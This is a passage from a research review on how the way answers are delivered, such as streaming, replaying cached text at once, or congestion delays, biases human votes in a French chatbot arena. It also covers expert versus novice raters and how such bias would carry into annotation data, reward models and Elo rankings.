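On 16 March 2026 the developers added a cache, which stored earlier answers to save the cost of generating new ones. It covered only the first answer in a conversation. If a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the server randomly either requested a new answer from the model, which the visitor watched streaming, or replayed one of up to five stored answers.

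The developers wanted replays to look like ordinary streams, so their code cut longer texts into about fifteen pieces and paused for a fifth of a second after each. But the server read both answers in a comparison together, and it cut the replay's pause short whenever the other model produced some text. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for fresh answers to the same set of prompts. Even with full pauses, a long replay would have taken only about three seconds, still much faster than anyone reads.

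The site showed neither answer until both models had begun, so visitors saw the two answers start together, even when one was a replay and the other was fresh. The draw therefore changed how fast the text appeared but not how long visitors waited for it to start.

The public data identify which answers were replays but not which could have been, so Chen and colleagues inferred eligibility from the conversation logs. They counted an answer as eligible if the same model had already given a fresh answer to the same prompt and someone had used that model and prompt together in the previous 48 hours. This gave 11,699 eligible answers between 16 March and 18 May, of which 65% were replays.

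The share of eligible answers that were replays rose from about 42% to 74% in early April, and some prompts and models had more replays than others. Chen and colleagues therefore compared replayed and fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt, and adjusted for the week. Within those groups, replays did not go to noticeably different visitors or at different times of day, and they appeared on the left and right equally often. They were 1.3% longer than fresh answers, and at least 93% of them matched an earlier fresh answer word for word.

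### How replays did in the vote

In the 474 decisive votes between a replayed and a fresh answer, the replay won 22%. To allow for differences between models and prompts, Chen and colleagues fitted an equation to all 1,005 decisive votes in conversations with an eligible answer:

W = β(R_left − R_right) + adjustments

W is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if the right one did, and R is 1 for a replay and 0 for a fresh answer. The adjustments cover the prompt, the pair of models, the week and which sides were eligible. The term in brackets is zero when both answers were replays or both were fresh, so β measures how much being replayed changes an answer's chance of winning against a fresh one.

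The estimated drop was 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4), with a plausible range of roughly 17 to 34 points. Students in the same class may influence each other's votes, but allowing for similar votes on the same prompt raised the standard error only to 4.8. In the 363 votes where the server could have replayed either answer, the drop was 30.3 points.

Chen and colleagues also compared votes on the same stored answer, which often streamed to one visitor and appeared all at once for another, typically within an hour or so. For 265 answers, both versions received decisive votes. On average, an answer won 57% of those votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. This comparison is not fully random, because an answer's first appearance was always a stream. But the drop was about the same, at 28.2 points, among the 44 answers for which every appearance was eligible for random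 assignment.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a fall in win rate from 57% to 29% equals a loss of about 1.2 points of quality. The laboratory comparison between text at 600 and 6,000 words a minute implied a difference of only about 0.2 points. Replaying a text in the arena cut its odds of winning by about 69%, which is also large compared with the effects of other features of presentation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive French-language votes from the same arena. After they adjusted for length, vocabulary and other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning.

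### What voters said about replays

Voters labeled the content of replayed answers as worse. The table shows, in percentage points, how replaying an answer changed how often voters applied each label to it relative to the competing answer.

| Label | Same model and prompt | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Useful | −6.3 | −9.1 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

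The drop in "useful" in the middle column could be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically significant. Showing a text faster cannot make it less complete or less correct, so the right-hand column shows voters attributing an effect of delivery to the content. Similarly, raters of sped-up surgical videos gave higher scores for skills that had little to do with speed.

Visitors chose the labels along with the vote, and a person who already prefers one answer may tick "incorrect" for the other to justify the choice. The labels therefore don't prove that voters held false beliefs about particular claims. Either way, an arena that collects reasons for votes cannot rely on them to show whether delivery influenced the votes, because these voters gave reasons about the answers' substance.

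### Whether replays changed who voted

Among visitors who voted, 36% called the answers equal, and having exactly one replay on the screen lowered that share by about 10 points. Some people who would have declared a tie apparently chose the fresh answer instead. If a tie counts as half a win, a replay lowers an answer's score by 15.9 points. That figure better describes the effect on everyone who voted, because the 25.8 points cover only decisive votes, which exclude ties.

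Chen and colleagues also calculated Lee bounds, which show how far a change in who votes could distort the result. They used conversations in which the server could have replayed only one of the two answers. Visitors picked a winner in 32.2% of these conversations when that answer was replayed and in 29.0% when it was streamed fresh, so about one in ten of the votes after a replay might not have happened without the replay. That answer won 20.6% of the votes when replayed and 51.7% when streamed fresh.

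If all the extra votes went against the replay, removing them raises its share to about 23% and leaves a gap of 29 points. If they all favoured the replay, removing them lowers its share to about 12% and widens the gap to 40 points. Allowing for sampling error extends the range to between 20 and 52 points. The method assumes that replays never made some visitors more likely to vote decisively and others less likely. If so, a change in who voted cannot explain the penalty.

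### Two replays side by side

A replay contrasts strongly with a fresh answer beside it, because its text is still while the other answer's text keeps appearing. The moving text could attract attention, or the finished answer could look odd next to it. Thumbs ratings can measure whether replays are also rated lower without this contrast, because visitors give them to one answer at a time. Votes can't measure this, since one answer must win even when both are replays.

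When both answers were fresh, each received a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. Compared with answers in those pairs, a replay beside a fresh answer received a thumbs-up 3.0 percentage points less often and a thumbs-down 2.1 points more often. When both answers were replays, the differences were 1.4 and 0.9 points. So nearly half the difference remained when neither answer was streaming. The exact proportion is uncertain because only 409 of the 11,699 eligible answers received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

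Showing both answers in full immediately would remove the contrast in how they appear, but it could still distort rankings if it hurts some answers more than others. When both answers were replays, the left one won 49% of the time. This is little evidence either way because the site assigned sides at random, so the left answer would win about half the time even if replays often made the worse answer win.

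### Longer answers

The estimated penalty was larger for longer answers.

| Average length of the two answers | Drop in chance of winning (points) | Standard error | Decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 300 characters | 19.1 | 10.0 | 188 |
| 300 to 1,500 characters | 33.8 | 13.5 | 272 |
| Over 1,500 characters | 48.1 | 6.4 | 545 |

We would expect this if the penalty came from what visitors saw on the screen. A newly generated ten-word answer appears almost as suddenly as a replayed one, whereas a long new answer may take half a minute to appear in full.

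The evidence that the penalty grows with length is weaker than the table suggests. The average of the three estimates, weighted by number of votes, is about 39 points, well above the 25.8 for the whole sample, so the estimates seem to depend on how the analysis divides the data. In a direct test, the penalty grew by 3.1 points for each log unit of length, with a standard error of 2.8. At that rate, the penalty for an answer five times as long would be only about 5 points larger, and the data are also consistent with no trend.

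### How far the result extends

The prompts were unusual because the server could replay an answer only when several people had asked the same thing. Many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, or exercises that people had copied word for word. The ten most common prompts supplied 62% of eligible answers, and a typical eligible answer was only about 60 characters long. The votes were less concentrated, and more than half came from comparisons of long answers. The prompt with the most votes accounted for only 6% of them, and leaving out that prompt gives a penalty of 24.3 points.

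Visitors who submitted repeated prompts were also unusually likely to have chosen which models could appear. They had done so in 81% of eligible cases, compared with about 26% in the larger sample for the congestion study. Someone who has picked a small model and a large one doesn't know which wrote each answer, and might guess that the instant answer came from the small one. The draw was still random for these visitors, so the estimate is not biased, but part of the penalty could reflect guesses about which model wrote which answer that a voter facing two unknown models would not make. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

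Errors in working out which answers were eligible seem to matter less. About 6% of replays have no earlier fresh answer in the logs, presumably because the public data omit some conversations. When Chen and colleagues counted an answer as eligible only if someone had used the same model and prompt in the previous 24 hours, the penalty was 24.0 points. Outdated answers don't explain the penalty either, since it is 24.7 points without prompts that depend on the date.

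The penalty was 28.8 points when neither answer came from a reasoning model, so it does not depend on how replays displayed a reasoning model's working. The site displays this working in a panel above the answer, and replays showed it all at once, which could have made it look less like live thought.

A harder problem is that a replay changes three things together. The text appears faster, the visitor doesn't see it unfold, and the complete answer is available for longer before the vote. When both answers streamed normally, the one that finished sooner was also available in full for longer, and it did not lose detectably more often. This counts against the possibility that the extra time hurts an answer by letting people look for mistakes. The votes still cannot separate the effect of speed from the effect of watching the text unfold.

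The result also concerns first impressions, because the cache held only first answers and just 9% of visitors in these conversations asked a second question. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 15.8% in conversations with one question but by 3.1% in longer ones. People choose whether to continue, so the length of the conversation may not be the cause of this difference. Still, if delivery affects votes as bold text does, its influence could fade once visitors have more of a model's writing to judge.

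### Slow streams on busy days

In their second study, Chen and colleagues examined what happens when both answers stream but one takes longer. The study covered 324,029 conversations with 110 models between February 2025 and May 2026. The median answer took 20 seconds to finish, including both the onset delay and the streaming.

The researchers defined slowness as how much longer an answer took than was typical for that model in that month, given how much text and reasoning the model produced. Comparing slow answers with fast ones directly would be misleading, because long answers take longer to write and models that reason at length may also be better.

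Even then, some kinds of text might be slower to generate. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using delays caused by congestion. When many people use a provider, all its answers slow down. Until October 2026, the arena's own server added to these delays because one slow model could hold up every other visitor's request. For each answer, they calculated how slow the same model had been for other visitors that day, and kept only the part of the answer's slowness that this predicted. You can tell little about the quality of a particular answer from other visitors' waiting times, so this part of the slowness is close to random.

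The remaining assumptions are that busy days do not bring different visitors or questions to a particular model, and that congestion affects people only through the time an answer takes. The data support the first fairly well, since prompts were about the same length on busy days and visitors were no more experienced. The second is less certain, because models wrote slightly less reasoning text when busy, and a blocked server may also have slowed the rest of the website.

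Across 80,205 decisive votes, slower answers won about as often as faster ones. Using congestion, the estimated effect of taking twice as long was a 2-point loss, with a 95% interval from a 5.4-point loss to a 1.4-point gain. This rules out a large benefit from slowness more firmly than it rules out a penalty. Ignoring which model was on the left gave a statistically significant loss of about 4.6 points per doubling. Slower answers also got slightly more thumbs-down.

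In the laboratory experiment that delayed a chatbot's first word, people rated the delayed answers as more thoughtful. The arena data don't contradict this, because congestion slows the writing as well as the first word, and most of the arena answers already took many seconds.

### Follow-up questions

Waiting had a clearer effect on whether people kept using the arena. Visitors asked a second question in 23% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate based on congestion was similar but only just statistically significant. Comparing the same visitor's slower and faster conversations also gave a similar result.

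Most of the loss came from very long waits. Visitors continued at nearly the same rate across the fastest 80% of conversations, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest 10%, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the share who continued was 3.6 percentage points lower. These figures include slowness from all causes, not just congestion, so differences between questions may still affect them.

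Replays shortened the wait but did not detectably change whether visitors asked a second question. These conversations are a weak test of whether waiting time affects follow-up questions, because few people continue after a question like "What is the capital of France?"

To see whether waiting matters outside an arena, Chen and colleagues studied everyday conversations with ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) had collected these for *WildChat* by offering free access to the chatbot, without an account, to people who agreed to share their transcripts. Users talked to one model at a time and gave no ratings, so the data can show whether they continued the conversation but not what they thought of an answer.

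Chen and colleagues again used congestion, this time comparing models that people used during the same hour. They analyzed 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025, which took a median of 6 seconds. Users sent another message after 39% of replies. When congestion made a reply take about 2.7 times as long, that share fell by 1.8 percentage points.

The estimates behind this average varied widely by model. GPT-3.5 models showed a clear drop of 1.9 points, but the estimate for newer models was a 1.3-point increase that could easily be due to chance. Unlike in the arena, most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest tenth, not among the longest waits.

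Automated use may explain some of this. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found large spikes in WildChat traffic late in the period, caused by many prompts that used identical templates for tasks such as translation. They excluded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this traffic. Chen and colleagues kept the later data and removed only IP addresses that started more than 50 conversations in a day, which would miss automated traffic spread over many addresses. In their sample, users sent a second message after only 17.6% of first replies, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported that about 41% of conversations in the original collection had more than one exchange.

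A conversation that ends after one prompt isn't a sign of impatience if a program sent the prompt. The GPT-3.5 result is probably the most reliable part of the WildChat study, because GPT-3.5 models were most common in the earlier period. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users resemble the heaviest users of a mainstream chatbot, so even this result may not apply to casual users.

### What the votes mean for each account

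The replay results are hard to reconcile with the idea that blind voters judge only the text. They are also evidence against the idea that people see an instant answer as more competent. People in the forecasting experiments trusted faster algorithms more, but they were judging a number they could not inspect. The arena's voters, who could read the answers, called instant ones incorrect more often than streamed ones.

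Explanations based on effort correctly predict the direction of the effect. But the simple form of the effort heuristic also implies that people should rate an answer higher when it takes longer to write, and the congestion study found no sign of that. The labour illusion fits better. On the simulated travel website, showing the work made people value the service more, but stretching the same display over a longer wait did not. A stream likewise shows the same words whether it takes 20 seconds or 40. However, nobody asked the arena's voters how much work they thought had gone into an answer. Instead of judging effort, they may have taken the instant block for a stock reply that wasn't written for them.

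Fluency theory can easily explain the congestion result. A typical answer in that study had about 1,750 characters, or roughly 290 words at six characters a word. If it took 20 seconds to appear, it streamed at nearly 900 words a minute, more than three times average reading speed. If it took twice as long, the text would still appear faster than most people read. It would be no harder to read, so the theory predicts little change in votes.

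The same arithmetic makes the replay penalty hard to explain with this theory. If ordinary streams already outpace readers, showing the whole text at once removes no waiting and should leave ratings about the same. The theory predicts a penalty only if a full block is harder to read than a fast stream. Some evidence supports this, since laboratory participants found 6,000 words a minute less comfortable than 600. But their quality ratings fell by far less than the arena's votes would imply. Direct comparison could enlarge the effect, and the two-replay check suggests that contrast accounts for part of the penalty, but neither shows that reading ease is the cause.

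Nobody measured how easy the arena's answers were to read, so a supporter of fluency theory can say after the fact that blocks must have been harder to process, and the votes cannot confirm or refute it. The idea that ease amplifies existing reactions is easier to test. If it is right, and all-at-once display makes answers harder to process, that display should hurt good answers and help bad ones. Chen and colleagues did not report the penalty separately for strong and weak answers, though the arena's records might allow a rough test using the models' rankings.

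## Whether expert and novice raters respond differently to speed

None of the experiments on AI text described so far compared experts with novices, and the studies of sped-up surgery used only crowd raters. The evidence on expertise is therefore indirect and comes from research on chatbot delays, surgical assessment, belief in repeated statements, and music competitions.

A rater can be an expert in the subject of an answer, in evaluating that kind of work, or just in using chatbots. These kinds of expertise may not have the same effect on how raters respond to speed.

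### What expertise could change

Experts may have firmer criteria than novices. A tax lawyer who knows which exemption applies can check whether an answer names it, and has less need to rely on how easy the answer was to read. If so, delivery speed, whether fast or slow, should affect experts' ratings less than novices'.

Experts may also read faster in their own field, so a faster pace would suit them. If a 300-word answer streams at 300 words a minute, it takes a minute to appear. A novice who reads 250 words a minute never has to wait for it, but an expert who reads 400 words a minute could have finished in 45 seconds, and so spends 15 seconds waiting. At 900 words a minute, roughly the typical rate in the French arena, the text appears faster than either of them reads. Differences in reading speed should therefore matter only when streams are slow or when experts skim.

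A third possibility is that experts rely on speed more than novices do. Surgeons know from experience that skilled colleagues tend to finish sooner, so they might give a sped-up recording more credit than a crowd rater would.

### Experienced chatbot users

In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) asked 202 students to use a chatbot to find a better mobile phone plan. The onset delay was about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds for 67 students and averaged 2.3 seconds for the other 135. The chatbot followed the same dialogues in both conditions.

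About 46% of the students had never used a chatbot. After the conversation, everyone rated its social presence, the sense of human contact, on a seven-point scale.

| | Instant replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used one before | 4.25 | 3.74 |

Delaying the chatbot's replies made it seem more human to novices and less human to experienced users. The two groups' reactions to the delay clearly differed (p = 0.002), but the drop among experienced users was only just significant. The groups gave almost the same ratings when replies were delayed, so they disagreed mainly about instant replies.

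Gnewuch and colleagues think novices expected the chatbot to take as long as a person would, while experienced users expected an immediate reply. They did not ask participants about these expectations, because the question would have drawn attention to the delay. The researchers also could not assign experience at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The study did not measure answer quality, and a chatbot can seem less human without seeming less accurate. Although the researchers found an indirect effect on students' intention to use the chatbot through social presence, average intention hardly changed. With the delay, it rose from 4.20 to 4.34 among novices and fell from 4.66 to 4.58 among experienced users.

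The direction of these effects may also have changed since the experiment. Its experienced users were probably used to chatbots that sent short, immediate replies, but people now also use reasoning models, which take longer to answer. The participants in Tan and colleagues' later experiment all used AI assistants regularly, and they found answers more thoughtful after a nine-second wait than after a two-second one. People may learn from experience what pace to expect without always coming to prefer a fast one.

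Knowing the subject may also matter. Gnewuch and colleagues cite a study of product recommendation websites by Tsekouras and colleagues (2022), in which people familiar with the type of product, such as cars, reacted less positively to a delay than people who were not. One explanation is that they had less need to treat the wait as a sign of a careful search, which would fit the idea that experts rely less on indirect clues.

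### Surgeons who rate surgeons

In *Concordance Between Expert and Nonexpert Ratings of Condensed Video-Based Trainee Operative Performance*, Scully, Deal and colleagues (2020) compared how experts and nonexperts rated full and condensed surgical recordings. All 13 raters were surgeons, but only five were experts in evaluating trainees. They rated trainees in six operations, each available in a full and a condensed version.

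The two groups' scores differed by 0.16 to 0.25 standard deviations on the four rating scales, and none of the differences was significant. With so few raters, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

The two groups may have reacted differently to condensing even though it had no overall effect. If it had raised the five experts' scores by 0.16 and lowered the other eight surgeons' scores by 0.10, the overall average would not have changed. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether expertise alters the effect of editing, and even weaker evidence about speed, because condensing removes footage rather than playing it faster.

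*Video assessment of laparoscopic skills by novices and experts* (2017) compared raters with a larger gap in training. Four novices and four surgeons scored 59 recordings of a stitching task on a five-point scale. The two groups gave similar average scores and agreed very closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a measure that falls when one group scores more generously than the other.

Surgeons and novices named similar signs of skill, such as control of the instruments. But novices said they needed to watch about 14 videos before they could grade confidently, compared with 8.5 for surgeons. If people rely more on ease when they are unsure, as Forster argues, novices might be more influenced by delivery, at least at the start.

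The similar scores suggest the opposite. If novices and surgeons look for the same signs, and faster playback makes those signs look better, both groups could give inflated scores. But the study did not vary speed, and two groups can agree almost perfectly on ordinary footage and still react differently when it is sped up, so the high agreement fits either possibility.

### Whether knowledge protects against ease

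Psychologists have studied the role of knowledge most closely through the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more if you have seen it before. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and most explanations attribute at least part of the effect to this ease. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies overstated it.

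*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found that repeating a false claim, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", made people more likely to believe it even when they knew the correct answer. Researchers had long assumed that repetition would not affect people who knew the facts.

Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people decide. In one, people first search their memory and go by ease only if they find nothing. In the other, ease can settle the matter before they search. Let K be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that ease leads them to answer "true", and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. For a false statement, the models give

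Knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K)(F + (1 − F)G)

Ease first: P("true") = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose a rater has a 90% chance of retrieving the right fact and, when guessing, guesses "true" half the time. If easier processing raises F from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance of accepting a false claim rises from 5.5% to 6.5% when knowledge comes first, and from 14.5% to 33.5% when ease comes first. For a rater with no knowledge of the subject, the rise is the same under both models, from 55% to 65%. Expertise therefore protects strongly against the influence of ease if knowledge comes first, but not at all if ease does.

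Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. It revises the knowledge-first model so that refuting a false statement can be harder than confirming a true one. With that change, the two models did about equally well on seven earlier data sets.

They then ran two experiments with 324 people in total. In the first, repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, in plausible false ones by 0.25 and in implausible false ones by 0.17. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the ease-first model did not. Knowledge seems to have weakened the effect of repetition without removing it.

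In the second experiment, people read a hint before each statement. For example, before reading that a helicopter (or a glider) is an airplane without an engine, some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, while others read an irrelevant fact. Relevant hints made people much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, though the data still differed significantly from its predictions.

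For AI answers, this suggests that expertise protects raters best against claims they can immediately see are absurd, and less well against plausible mistakes in otherwise sound answers. Experts may also benefit from checking facts as they read, since Ye and colleagues suggest that judging whether a statement is true when first seeing it can weaken the later influence of repetition.

However, these studies changed how familiar a statement was, not how fast it appeared. Vogel and colleagues found that making statements easier to see affected belief much less than repeating their content did. Streaming speed could have a different effect from both. The results therefore show how knowledge and ease of processing can have opposing effects on belief, but not how much an expert would react to a fast answer.

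### What musicians see and hear

Experts can be sensitive to presentation even in their own field. Wilbiks and Yi (2022), in *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, describe an experiment by Griffiths and Reay that combined good and poor sound with good and poor video. People rated poor sound with good video higher than good sound with poor video on all three measures of performance. Musical training had no significant effect on the ratings.

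This study is the closest musical equivalent to changing how a fixed text is delivered, because the experimenters varied the video separately from the sound. But trained and untrained people can give similar ratings overall and still differ in how much the video influences them.

In a set of experiments, Tsay (2013) gave people six-second clips of the top three finalists in music competitions and asked them to pick the winner. According to *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026), both novices and professional musicians picked the winner most often from silent video, although most people in the experiments thought that sound mattered more.

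*Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction* (Samma, Honda and Fujii, 2025) repeated the test with 301 people and clips of Japanese school brass bands. Within each set of three clips, the bands played the same piece and the camera angles were similar. The table shows how often people picked the band or soloist that the competition's jury had ranked highest. Guessing would give 33%.

| Who judged | Silent video | Sound only | Video with sound |
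|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay: novices | 46% | 29% | 35% |
| Tsay: professional musicians | 47% | 26% | 30% |
| Samma and colleagues: non-musicians | 43% | 36% | 38% |
| Samma and colleagues: other musicians | 50% | 29% | 32% |
| Samma and colleagues: brass-band musicians | 37% | 39% | 37% |

In Samma and colleagues' study, only brass-band musicians reliably beat chance with sound alone, and they gained nothing from silent video. Musicians from other fields showed a strong advantage for silent video. This suggests that general training is not enough and expertise has to match what people are judging. By analogy, a physicist rating legal advice may be as affected by delivery as anyone else.

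The comparison with non-musicians is less certain. Non-musicians also scored highest with silent video, but only 13 to 21 of them saw each type of clip, so the study could have missed a real difference between the two groups.

Vogt and colleagues found a similar pattern with 104 people and clips from violin competitions. Being a professional violinist or violist predicted better choices from sound alone but not from silent video or video with sound. Only six participants were professionals, so this finding tentatively supports the value of matching expertise.

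The competition results are also limited as evidence of bias, because a choice counted as correct if it matched the jury's, and the jury both saw and heard the performances. Silent clips may reveal the winner because the jury responded to appearances or because good players move differently. The movement could therefore be real evidence of skill, as speed often is in surgery.

The size of the difference in quality matters too. In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) reproduced Tsay's result with the original clips. But when they paired winners with players eliminated in earlier rounds, people chose the winner 68% of the time from sound and 45% from silent video, where guessing would give 50%.

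Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality*, tested this idea with 155 Japanese participants, using competitions for the piano and the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese stringed instrument. For both instruments, sound worked better relative to silent video when the players were further apart in rank. Silent video worked better than sound for closely matched pianists, and sound worked better for shamisen players who were far apart. There was no meaningful difference for pianists who were far apart or for closely matched shamisen players.

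Chiba and colleagues describe their participants as novices, so their study does not show that presentation sways experts. It does suggest that expertise might help least when two AI answers are both correct and well argued. An expert may then find little difference in substance between them, so delivery could have more influence on the choice.

### Firmer criteria or a different pace

The evidence slightly favours the idea that experts have firmer criteria, but only when their knowledge bears directly on the judgment. Brass-band musicians judging brass bands and people judging implausible claims both seemed less swayed by irrelevant cues. Professional musicians whose expertise matched the competition less closely did no better than novices, and helpful hints did not protect people from the influence of repetition.

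No comparable evidence shows that experts prefer a different pace because they read faster. Gnewuch and colleagues found that experience can reverse how people react to delay, but they attribute this to expectations, not reading speed. An expert could therefore be less sensitive than a novice to how easily a text reads and still react strongly to an unexpected wait.

In the French arena, the penalty for showing an answer all at once seemed smaller for short answers. Voters' knowledge may explain this, since many short answers dealt with simple facts that most voters could check from memory. But short answers also appear almost at once when streamed, which could explain the smaller penalty regardless of what voters knew.

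## Paid annotation: from rater pace to reward models and rankings

Paid annotators often compare answers that models wrote earlier, so they may never see text stream onto a screen. Rushing is a more obvious risk, because some platforms time their work. None of the annotation studies below varied how fast the answers appeared, so we can't tell from them how much display speed changes paid judgments. But we can calculate how an effect of a given size would change a ranking, and see how a reward model could end up scoring answers as if the effect were a preference about the text.

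### How annotators see and compare answers

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of more than 40,000 comparisons for training reward models. Seventeen models had written the answers before the annotators saw them. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-grade scale and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use AI tools. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and experience as software engineers for code.

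When both answers already exist, an annotation tool can show them in full at the same moment, so annotators see no difference in initial delay or streaming speed. Streaming matters again if annotators write their own prompts and models answer live, as in an arena.

Annotators can also control the pace. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 paid online workers compared stored answers from a set of 1,000 pairs. Each answer stayed blurred except where the annotator moved the mouse, so the software could record which words people read and for how long.

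The time people spend on a comparison varies widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took a median of 47 or 48 seconds per judgment, depending on the dataset, excluding idle pauses. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Asking them to mark specific passages as well raised this only to 455 seconds, probably because careful reading already took most of the time.

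The average answer in *HelpSteer3-Preference* is 1,695 characters long, or about 280 English words. At 250 words a minute, a rater would need over two minutes to read two such answers, and almost two more to read the conversation before them. A rater who judged the pair in under a minute would have to skim or skip much of the text.

### Pressure to work fast

In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes doing AI training work, including reviewing AI output, on timed tasks. The platform calculated performance from the time workers spent and gave a task to someone else if they went over the limit. Salomons had to rush work that needed accuracy. This is one person's account, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, also lists time pressure among the working conditions of American data workers.

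A fixed fee can reward raters for working quickly, even without a timer. De Langis and colleagues paid each person $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so someone who finished in 15 minutes earned $12 an hour, while someone who took 30 minutes earned $6. *DxHF* (2025), which presents an interface that helps people compare long answers by highlighting differences between their claims, notes that some crowd annotators work carefully while others rush.

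Unpaid raters can hurry too. Termignon and colleagues warn that some visitors to the French arena may vote based on length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully.

### Time spent and agreement between annotators

Spending longer on a comparison doesn't necessarily mean judging it better. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators who disagreed with each other spent longer on each word than those who agreed (338 milliseconds compared with 315). They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, but re-reading in general was more common among annotators who agreed.

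Difficult pairs may explain the slower reading, because they could both take longer and divide opinion, so the study doesn't show that hurrying people would make them agree more. The mouse-controlled display also slowed some participants, so the times may not match those in ordinary annotation.

Annotators tended to skip the ends of answers, especially the answers they rejected. Those who agreed and those who disagreed read about the same share of the words. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because annotators who all skip the last paragraph can all miss the same mistake.

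People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They were more consistent when they had first rated one answer "much better" (74%) than "slightly better" (59%). A small effect of delivery is more likely to change a choice when the preference is weak.

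*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in their surroundings. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Delivery speed could plausibly be one of those cues, but this analysis can't show whether it is.

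### What identical display leaves unsolved

Showing both answers in full removes the difference in how they appear, but it doesn't give raters enough time to read them. A psychological model of decision-making shows how rushing could still affect the data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) both use versions of this model.

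In this model, known as drift-diffusion, a rater gathers noisy evidence about two answers until it favours one of them strongly enough. Large differences in quality usually lead to quick choices, and small differences to slow ones. If b is the amount of evidence the rater requires, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−2b(q_A − q_B))

When b is 0.5, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Raters in a hurry presumably settle for less evidence, which would lower b. If b falls to 0.25, an answer with a quality lead of 1 wins 62% of comparisons instead of 73%. The better answer still wins more often, but developers need more comparisons to measure its lead.

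If hurrying makes raters skip text, it could also change which answer wins, even when both answers are displayed the same way. An answer with a serious mistake in its last paragraph would benefit more than one with the same mistake in its first line.

Because quick choices can indicate strong preferences, some researchers want to train reward models on response times as well as choices. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) tried this with judgments by 227 crowd workers. They compared each person's times only with that person's other times and accounted for text length. Response times still did not help, whereas using agreement between annotators raised the reward model's benchmark score by 3 percentage points. The researchers suspect that extra questions in the annotation task obscured the link between time and preference.

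Slow streaming would obscure it further because the recorded time would include waiting for text. A developer who took a rater's long response times as a sign of weak preferences could mistake slow delivery for indecision.

### What a delivery effect does to a rating

A delivery effect is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. With d again standing for the effect of delivery, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

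log-odds(A beats B) = (q_A − q_B) + (d_A − d_B)

Equal delivery terms cancel, but a loss that affects only A counts in full. In the French arena, identical texts won 57% of decisive votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared all at once. The size of that drop is

ln(0.57 / 0.43) − ln(0.29 / 0.71) = 0.28 − (−0.90) = 1.18

Leaderboards often use the Elo scale, originally from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. To convert log-odds to Elo points, Zilinskas and colleagues multiply by 400 / ln 10, or about 174. A loss of 1.18 in log-odds is therefore about 204 Elo points.

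Few models would lose the full amount, because an arena would probably replay only some of their answers. Suppose a model normally wins 57% of its votes, and a tenth of its answers appear at once against streamed rivals. Its win rate would fall to 54.2% and its rating by about 20 Elo points. If the arena replayed a tenth of every model's answers, most models would lose a similar amount and their order would change little.

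A loss of 20 points can matter when models are close. On *Copilot Arena*'s leaderboard of code-writing models (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), only about 38 Elo points separated the first of ten models from the last. But the French estimate comes from repeated and often simple prompts, so it may not apply to code or to most chatbot questions.

### How a reward model can mistake speed for length

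A reward model is never given delivery times, so it can reproduce their effect on ratings only through features of the text. Length is an obvious candidate, since longer answers take longer to stream.

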